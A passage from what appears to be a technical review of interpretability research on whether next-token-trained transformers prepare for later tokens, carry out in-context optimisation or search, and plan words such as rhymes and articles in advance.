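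A toy task shows when pre-caching is necessary. The network sees ten random tokens and then must output the token that most often followed "A" among them. The random tokens are unpredictable, so noticing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the network while it is reading them. With ordinary training, the network solved the task almost perfectly, but with myopic training it reached only 76% accuracy on the first answer token. Myopic training was enough for a simpler version, where the answer was just the most frequent token. That version takes one attention step, while the harder one takes two, and the first of those is useless until there is a second step that uses its result.

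#### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Researchers often train small transformers on lists of legal moves and check whether probes can recover the positions of the discs, which the lists never state. Earlier studies found that these networks represent the board, but unreliably, especially when two boards allow the same next moves.

The training signal is one possible explanation. Rofin and colleagues call a square useful if flipping the disc on it would change which moves are legal next. In their six-layer network, probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient on how the network represents a square.

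| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part has no clear effect for squares that don't matter yet. The network learns them anyway, partly through pre-caching but apparently more through sharing. So a network can track something it has no present use for, even something it will need later, when little of that tracking is preparation. The result comes from a single training run and covers only the sixteen central squares.

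#### Children's stories

Pre-caching made a much larger difference when the same researchers trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76 nats. The ordinary models therefore gave the actual next token, on geometric average, more than twice the probability that the myopic ones did.

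The myopic models still learned basic grammar. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model. The exception among the features tested was a token's position in the original story. The models saw only 64-token excerpts, so they had to infer that position from the content. In the middle layers, the pre-cached part of the gradient influenced this feature more than the direct part did.

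This gap is about six times the one in GPT-2, although these networks are far smaller, so pre-caching doesn't simply grow with the number of parameters. The two experiments used different texts and numbers of layers. The TinyStories models also trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of the gap may be due to slower learning with myopic training rather than a permanent limit.

#### Gemma 2 and tokens further ahead

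Repeating the training run is too expensive for a larger model, so for Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google, Rofin and colleagues worked with the finished network. They took 14,565 features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one at a position where it was strongly active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The score for a feature is

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

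A high *Q* suggests pre-caching. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, so nearly all of its effect was on the next token. A feature for class and method definitions in code scored about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were more common at both extremes than other features. This makes sense for code, where an opening bracket or a definition can determine what has to come many tokens later.

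They then tested whether these high-*Q* features are what makes upcoming tokens readable. They trained a linear map to predict, from an activation, tokens up to five positions further ahead, and compared the map's main directions with each feature's direction. The similarity correlated negatively with *Q* at every distance. The features that helped most in predicting upcoming tokens tended to have an immediate effect, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

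I would be wrong to read this as showing that Gemma does not prepare at all.

In the sine task, for example, the network stored a value it used to compute later outputs, not the outputs themselves. A linear map trained to predict upcoming tokens could easily miss such values. *Q* also describes only the finished model, not how its features arose during training.

The result also doesn't rule out planned targets. If a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an", that representation improves the prediction of "an", so the direct part of the gradient can produce it. Even myopic training could therefore, in principle, lead without pre-caching to a planned target that affects the next word.

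### What supplying the true tokens does to the signal

Teacher forcing, in which the network always receives the true earlier tokens during training, can make the off-diagonal terms disappear where preparation would be most useful. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a path-finding puzzle. Several separate paths lead from a start node, and one ends at the goal. The network receives the start, the goal and all the connections in random order, and must write out the path from start to goal.

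For example, the paths might be 5→12→31→8 and 5→40→3→27, with 27 as the goal. The answer is 5, 40, 3, 27. Only the choice of 40 is difficult, and it becomes easy if one works backwards from 27, since 3 leads to 27 and 40 leads to 3. But during training the network receives the correct node, 40, before it has to predict 3, so it can look up which node comes after 40. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

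Once the network has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later nodes and the gradients from that loss are close to zero. This leaves the loss on the first node as the only signal for learning to trace the path backwards. That signal is hard to learn from because a chain of lookups gives the right node only if every step is right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible chains, and almost all of them do no better than guessing.

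The experiments support this. With *d* paths to choose from, the networks found the right one about 1/*d* of the time, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. This was true of small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. When given a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that path to its end in nearly every case, whether or not it led to the goal. Even networks trained from scratch could learn the task when the training answers were reversed to begin at the goal.

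Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem. An author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page. A network given both the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution without learning how the author planned them. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test.

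But the path puzzle is an extreme case. Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that networks can learn it with teacher forcing in alternative settings. Ordinary text also contains many partial clues about what comes later, so a network can lower its loss by learning some of them before it learns the rest. The sine task also allows gradual improvement, since each correct sine brings the sum closer to the target, and it has no earlier answers to copy. This probably explains why next-token training taught the network to prepare for later tokens in the sine task but not in the path puzzle.

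### Predicting several tokens at once

Developers can strengthen the signal by changing the loss. In multi-token training, the network has several output heads and has to predict the next *k* tokens from the same position:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k

When *k* is 1, this is ordinary next-token training. When *k* is larger, information about later tokens directly improves the score at the current position, even if no later position uses it. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were trained with this method, so a model without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning isn't necessarily a base model in the strict sense of being trained only on next-token loss.

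*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token training on several puzzles. Every trained model wrote its answer one token at a time. On a path puzzle with two paths of five nodes each, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data was used, while training to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding variable values that satisfy every clause, next-token training solved 10.4% of problems and training to predict seven tokens solved 87.5%. The difference was smaller on Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number. Next-token training solved 60.3% of those problems and multi-token training solved 64.9%.

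They also proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer, why the next-token loss fails on a small path puzzle. The transformer can solve the puzzle if its first layer attends to the goal, which sits just before the final position, and its second layer finds the node that leads there. But at the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions, so the next-token gradient pushes the first layer towards positions where the answer might appear. The answer is never at the goal's position, so training moves the first layer away from attending to the goal. With two-token training, the goal is itself one of the tokens to predict, so the first layer learns to attend to it.

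The shortcut is thus only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues tested this with a tree in which the path branches at every step, so knowing the previous node is never enough to determine the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task and improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), even multi-token training with four heads failed on a puzzle with five paths of length five.

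### How far ahead the computation reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared the internal states of models trained with each loss. They compressed a model's activations on a prompt into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for its final-layer state at each token it then wrote, and measured how much information the codes shared. If the prompt's code shares information with the code for the state ten tokens later, the model's computation on the prompt is related to what it does at that later token.

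How much information the prompt's code shared with later tokens depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. For path-finding it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, as one would expect if the network worked backwards from the goal. Both patterns appeared with next-token training as well as with multi-token training.

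Multi-token training had no consistent advantage in accuracy either. On short paths, the model found a correct path 92% of the time with next-token training and 88% with multi-token training. On longer paths, it did so 60% and 85% of the time. These graphs always used the same two tokens for the start and the goal, and each contained two correct paths, so the results don't contradict the failures on Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle.

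The models also retained information about the correct path they didn't take. On short paths, the next-token model's prompt code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. Shared information is only a statistical relationship, so it doesn't establish that the model compares the paths before choosing one, though it might suggest this. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the output changed too, and they don't treat shared information as a direct measure of planning.

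Next-token training therefore rewards preparing for later tokens, though how much depends on the task and probably on the size of the model. But a network can prepare without pursuing anything. In the sine task, it computes sin(10*x*) at every position, whether or not a later position will need it. This doesn't amount to even a planned target, because the network neither compares outcomes nor chooses between actions. The off-diagonal terms favour the computation because it makes fixed later tokens easier to predict, and they never reward a computation for changing what those tokens are.

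## Whether the forward pass carries out an optimisation

A network has an in-context objective only if its forward pass reduces or increases some quantity as it reads, so preparing for later tokens isn't enough. The clearest cases come from small transformers that learn to continue sequences of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the network as constructing a learning objective during the forward pass and then solving it by optimisation.

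### A gradient step made of attention

Take the sequence 4, 2, 1, in which each number is half the one before. To predict the next number, we can assume that x(next) = *w*·x and look for a weight *w* that fits the pairs seen so far, 4→2 and 2→1. The squared error on these pairs is

L(w) = ½(2 − 4w)² + ½(1 − 2w)²

At *w* = 0 the error is 2.5 and the gradient is −(4×2 + 2×1) = −10. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.05 therefore gives

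w = 0 + 0.05 × (4×2 + 2×1) = 0.5

The error falls to zero, and the prediction for the next number is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

An attention head can get the same result without storing *w* anywhere. Let its keys be 4 and 2 (the earlier numbers), its values 2 and 1 (the numbers that followed them), and its query 1 (the current number). Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results:

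2 × (4×1) + 1 × (2×1) = 10

If the head's output matrix multiplies this by 0.05, the head outputs 0.5. Gradient descent does the same calculation, except that it multiplies by the current number at the end and attention does so at the start.

With the same keys, values and query, softmax attention would give the two values weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and output 1.88. A weighted average of 2 and 1 always lies between them, so this kind of retrieval can't extrapolate to 0.5.

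In the general version, the elements *s* are vectors and the weight is a matrix Φ. The in-context objective is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖², summed over all neighbouring pairs read so far

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one linear attention head, with suitable weights, makes exactly one gradient step on this objective at every position in parallel. The step can start from a nonzero weight. If the starting weight in the example is 0.2, the values become the prediction errors at that weight, 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The correction is 0.05 × (4×1.2 + 2×0.6) = 0.3, which again brings the weight to 0.5.

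A real network would have to meet two requirements of this construction by itself. First, each position must hold the previous element as well as the current one, so an earlier layer has to copy the previous element there. Second, the step size must suit the sequence. In the example, 0.05 is exactly right because it equals 1/(4² + 2²). The sequence 8, 4, 2 follows the same rule but needs a step of 1/80. With a step of 0.05, *w* = 0.05 × (8×4 + 4×2) = 2, and the head predicts 4 instead of 1.

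A second construction, for deeper networks, deals with this problem by using most of its layers to gradually approximate the matrix version of dividing by the sum of squares. One gradient step then gives nearly the best-fitting Φ, whatever the scale of the sequence.

### What the trained networks do

These constructions show that attention can do such a computation, but not that training leads to it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained transformers to predict the next element of synthetic sequences, using squared error, the usual counterpart of next-token loss for continuous values. A new random matrix generated each sequence, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising one rule.

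A single layer of linear attention learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly. Its weight matrices had the predicted pattern, and gradient descent with a fitted step size and starting weight reproduced its outputs. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the algorithm is visible in the weights.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. For six layers of linear attention, the researchers found a formula that described the trained network well with 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200, but they couldn't map it exactly onto their construction, so they used probes. A linear probe for the next element became more accurate with each layer and with more context, as expected if the network gradually improves an internal prediction. A probe for the rescaled inputs that the deeper construction requires improved in the same way.

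Standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks gave similar results. Their first layer learned to copy the previous element into the current position. When the researchers replaced a later softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, the loss hardly changed, provided that the elements had enough dimensions. As the context grew, the error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the constructed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to resemble the network.

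This is evidence against the rival explanation that the model uses an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier elements similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. An induction head needs a strongly non-linear softmax, and its predictions get much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

It is weaker evidence for gradient descent in particular. Any method that approaches the least-squares solution layer by layer would make the next element easier to read in later layers and could produce a similar error curve.

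### When training provably leads there

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training a single layer of linear attention can converge to the one-step algorithm. Each sequence follows xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is a diagonal matrix that rotates each coordinate in the complex plane without changing its size.

The proof needs a condition on the first element of the sequences, which holds, for example, if its coordinates are independent, identically distributed and have mean zero. It also assumes that the relevant weight matrices start diagonal. Under these assumptions, training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps produces a network whose forward pass takes one gradient step from Φ = 0 on the least-squares objective.

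The resulting network can still predict badly. If the first element comes from a normal distribution, the network's prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, even with very long training sequences. The cause is again the fixed step size. With a long context, the network in effect multiplies the correct value of a coordinate by *cx*², where *x* is the size of that coordinate in the sequence and *c* depends on the learned weights. To minimise the squared error, training has to minimise the average of x²(1 − cx²)², which gives

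c = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²)

for a normal distribution with variance σ². Since the average of *x*² is σ², the average of *cx*² is 1/5. Sequences with large values dominate the squared error, so training settles on a step that is safe for them and far too small for most others. If the non-zero coordinate has the same size in every sequence, a single step is enough, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the network then learns to predict correctly.

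When every sequence begins with a vector of ones, which violates the condition, the trained network provably does not do plain gradient descent on the least-squares objective. In simulations it appeared to do a preconditioned version, in which a matrix rescales the gradient before the step. So even one linear layer trained on very simple data learns plain gradient descent only under particular conditions. The looser claim that it learns to reduce a squared error holds up better, but only simulations support it outside those conditions.

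### An objective that serves the loss

In all of these cases, the network reduces a prediction error on the sequence it is reading, which is how it lowers its training loss. The fitted Φ exists only in the activations for that sequence. The network starts the next sequence from the same initial weight, so this mechanism does not carry an aim from one text to another.

It is debatable whether this is an inner optimiser by the 2019 definition, which requires a search over options by an explicitly represented criterion. In the worked example, the head adds up products whose sum equals a gradient step, but it never computes the error of 2.5 or compares two values of *w*. A deep network that improves its prediction over many layers fits the definition better. Von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a concrete toy model of the inner optimisers Hubinger and colleagues described.

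However, the in-context objective differs from the training loss, and the two can diverge on unfamiliar sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from dynamical systems, then tested them on regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The task is to learn how *y* depends on *x*. But the networks had learned to pair every element with the next one, so they also used y₁ to predict x₂, although the two are unrelated.

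Suppose that *y* = 3*x* and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). The useful pairs are 1→3 and 2→6, and fitting them gives a weight of 3. The network also includes the false pair 3→2, and the best fit to all three is (3 + 6 + 12)/(1 + 9 + 4) = 1.5. In the experiment, predictions improved with more examples but remained worse than they could have been. The false pairs also caused the error to rise briefly before it fell, a pattern that other researchers had seen in large language models. Training a separator token to put between examples improved performance considerably.

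Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the network competently optimises for something that was a good stand-in for the intended objective only in training. But here the stand-in is also a prediction error. Minimising it makes the answers wrong without giving the network a reason to prefer one answer to another.

### Whether large language models do anything similar

Large language models also improve at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers have proposed that this works by gradient descent inside the forward pass, but the improvement alone can't establish that. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue that any model trained well on next tokens will adapt to its context, especially if each training text comes from one of several sources. Such a model might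 only be identifying which familiar source the text comes from, without fitting anything new.

Accurate predictions also don't establish how a model produced them. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples of a mathematical function and asked for its value at a new point. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was close to optimal here because the researchers had configured it for the kind of function being tested. The models did far better than they would have by copying the value at the nearest known point, which suggests they fit something to the examples, but several algorithms could produce the same errors. Akata and colleagues also use "base model" for any model before their own fine-tuning, so their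 results don't isolate the effect of next-token training.

#### Gradient descent as a redescription

A popular line of theory shows that reading a context has the same effect as changing the network's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the change. Suppose attention outputs 2 without some piece of context and 3 with it, and the next layer multiplies by 4. The result with the context is 12. Without the context, the result would still be 12 if the weight were 6. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the idea to Gemma 3 1B and Falcon 7B, where the altered weights gave almost the same output probabilities as the context. But the change depends on the token being processed, so the formula doesn't immediately give one set of weights that replaces the context for every query.

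As more context arrives, these equivalent weights change step by step, and the steps can be written as gradient descent, but so can any sequence of changes. If a weight goes from 4 to 6 and then to 5, we can describe this as a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −2*w* followed by another on the loss *w*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their result holds even for a network with random weights. Similarly, we can always find a reward function that makes an agent's behaviour look optimal. The finding about number sequences is more informative because the objective is the same for every sequence, and the researchers wrote it down before they examined the trained networks.

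#### Tests on pretrained models

Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that learning from examples in a prompt resembles fine-tuning the model on those examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of language model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and added a control, a network with random weights, which can't learn from examples. They measured whether the two procedures change the output of attention in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation. On one sentiment task, the trained model scored 0.05 and the random network scored 0.09. The random network also scored about as high or higher on most of the other tasks. A measure based on attention patterns gave more mixed results.

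They also point out an obstacle to an exact match between in-context learning and gradient descent. A gradient step on a layer's weights uses information from later layers, but in a forward pass each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. A variant of gradient descent that respects this limit matched in-context learning better on most measures, although the scores were still low.

In-context learning also differs from gradient descent in its sensitivity to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages the examples' gradients, so their order has no effect. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, a base model, eight examples from a news-classification task in ten orders, and its predictions varied with the order. They also calculated that the hand-built construction would need key and query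 matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

These studies are good evidence against the claim that a language model in effect fine-tunes all or much of itself as it reads. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a network fits a small model to part of its context, as happened with the number sequences. Such a process could be approximate, depend on the order of the examples, and use only a few of the network's components. Nobody has identified it in a large model's weights as clearly as in a single linear layer. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) bases a practical method on the idea of one gradient step per layer, but treats the idea as a guide rather than "a literal claim about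 frozen LLM computation".

An in-context objective might also be something other than prediction error. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts containing earlier attempts at a task and their scores. They prove that attention with suitably chosen weights can imitate a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They also found that several language models' outputs shifted towards the high-scoring examples. However, a model that only predicts text could show the same shift, because when a text lists somebody's attempts with rising scores, the next attempt will probably resemble the best ones so far.

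### Search over options

Fitting a model to a sequence is a different kind of optimisation from choosing a move by considering where it leads. The best-known evidence that a network can learn to do something like look-ahead comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024). The paper studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move in a single forward pass, without the program's hand-written search. The network is a transformer with one token position for each square of the board. In chess positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from its activations with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

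The network therefore uses information about future moves, though representing one good continuation isn't the same as comparing several. It also learned from games that the program played against itself, using moves that a hand-written search had favoured, rather than from text. The result shows what a transformer can compute in one pass, but not that next-token training on human writing would produce the same computation.

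Search is also difficult for transformers to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths in graphs. With carefully chosen training data, the networks learned to search. For each node, they stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer expanded these sets. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem.

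#### A proof for graph search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that next-token training can teach a two-layer transformer to perform depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph. The network receives a list of connections, a start and a goal, and writes out its route one node at a time. It moves to a connected node that it hasn't visited, or goes back a step if there is none.

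Suppose A leads to B and C, B is a dead end, and C leads to the goal, D. A valid route is A, B, A, C, D. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to unvisited nodes reachable from the current one and cancels the scores of visited nodes. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from. At B, only A has a substantial score, so the search goes back to A. From there it moves to C, which now has the highest score.

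Most of this search takes place in the written route, since a forward pass chooses only one move and the text records where the search has been. The training data are also special, consisting of correct search routes through a single graph shape with its labels shuffled. In the proof, the first layer is fixed in advance and only certain weights in the second are trained, from a chosen starting pattern. In this setting, what the network learns carries over to every other graph with the same number of nodes. In experiments with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states that Ma and Sojoudi tested.

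A deeper network can look further ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with *k* layers, for any *k* of at least 3, that checks whether the goal is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps of the current node. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, five can look 5, and ten can look 129. The horizon grows so quickly because each added layer combines the sets of reachable nodes from the layer before, which doubles the distance they cover. In the example, three layers are enough to go from A straight to C, since D is two steps from A.

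Unlike the two-layer search, this look-ahead hasn't been proved to arise from training. Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights by hand, and their construction lets each position read later ones, which an ordinary language model can't do. The look-ahead checks only whether the goal is within range, so it may not find the shortest path. Saparov and colleagues found reachable sets in trained networks, which suggests that training can produce something similar on small graphs.

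The look-ahead construction comes closer than the gradient step to searching by a criterion, because it tests the available moves against a goal. But that goal comes from the prompt and changes with it. In the two-layer case, where there is a proof of learning, the network searches because its training text contains records of searches.

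## Whether models work backwards from words they plan to write

In the graph-search experiments, the prompt includes the goal, but the first line of a rhyming couplet fixes only the sound of the second line's last word. That word would be a planned target only if the model picked it early and wrote towards it. The model could instead write most of the second line and look for a rhyme near the end.

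Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced what had led to "rabbit", they found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

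They then changed these features and had the model write the line again. With "rabbit" suppressed, it tended to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the model became much more likely to end on "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at tokens other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

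The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

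The planned word also affected the middle of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are usually active just before comparisons. After they suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools miss some of the features. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the examples they present are successes. The bigger problem for base models is that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production model with further training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether next-token training was enough to produce the planning.

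### From "accountant" back to "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen generalize the rhyming result into two conditions. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and that representation causes it to write the word after at least one other token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

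A model can plan a word in advance without working backwards from it to choose the words that come before. Given "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing what the capital is.

The article in "an accountant" is a better test because it depends on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen asked five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models to continue 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", with the right article. Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand. Only 105 call for "an", so a model that always writes "a" is right 77% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter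 models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Even the small models usually produced the intended noun when given the correct article, so their problem wasn't an inability to produce the answer. A similar counting task shows more clearly that they could produce the right answer without choosing the preceding word to match it. The correct continuation of "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" is "is 1", but small models produced text like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb.

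In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promoted "an". Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on them:

- Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. The probability of the correct article fell in the "an" cases.
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the same features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.
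- Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and the model can write it without information about the noun. The mid-sized models' response suggests that they have much of the mechanism but don't always activate it. When they failed to write "an", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded.

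Another possible explanation is that the direction for "accountant" happens to overlap with the output direction for "an", so boosting one also boosts the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features that promote the article. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but it seems unlikely to treat "is 1 dog" that way.

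The ability varies across languages. On a Spanish version of the task, where the noun determines "el" or "la", the models had few features for the planned noun, and intervening on them had little effect. The evidence for planning was stronger in Chinese, where numbers need a measure word that suits the noun, much as English has "a loaf of bread". In ten examples, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the second noun's measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with common cases, instead of learning one general mechanism.

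### Rhymes in open models

The same Qwen models did much less planning when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In most of the circuits they examined, the rhyme had little influence on how the model began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that represent "near the end of a line of poetry" became active. These features caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about the sound to match. When the researchers activated the features early, the model rhymed early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

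They also tried to change the rhyme in advance by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed as well, but that alone doesn't show whether they changed in a way that made room for the new rhyme.

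To find out, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, and let the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new sound. If the changed line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found a rhyming word more often there. It found one equally often with both, so the steering had changed the middle of the line without making it better suited to the new ending.

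They did find hints of planning over two or three words. In some couplets ending in "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase. When they boosted such features in simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

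*What's the plan?*, by Jim Maar, Denis Paperno and colleagues, reaches a more positive conclusion with a different test. It covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These are eleven pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions, plus Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. The researchers had each model write the second line of a couplet, then deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to complete what was left. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, nothing indicates that the text is a poem, so if the model still tends to supply an "-ick" word, the remaining words in the line must make that rhyme more likely.

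All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers then steered the models from one rhyme towards another by adding a vector to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". With the first line deleted, the steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered lines led to the original one.

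These results only partly conflict with those for Qwen, because doing better than chance is a lower bar than making the new rhyme more likely than the old line did. Subject matter may also be a confound. A line that ends in "wing" is often about birds. The next line will then be about birds too, and "sing" is a natural way to end it even without a plan. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line stays the same. But Maar and colleagues computed each steering vector by averaging over lines that end in words such as "light" and "night", so the vector may carry some of the lines' subject matter as well as their sound.

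These models mostly represent a sound in advance rather than a specific word. Steering between "light" and "night", which rhyme, changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering between different sounds worked better. Choosing the exact word in advance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", may require a larger model.

### Where the rhyme is stored and where the model reads it

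If a model chose its rhyme by the end of the first line, we might expect to find the rhyme at the line break, as in Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui looked for it there in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

They began with probes, which on ordinary text predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than such guessing. It also did better than probes at the first words of the second line. This advantage was clear in the largest model of each family and absent or uncertain in the smaller Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

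Then they swapped activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "silent doom" in one prompt and "silent dread" in the other, and the second line of both began "when suddenly they". If an activation from the "dread" version makes the model complete the "doom" version with "heard a creaking bed", that activation carries the rhyme the model is using. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they swapped every layer's activations at one position.

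| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

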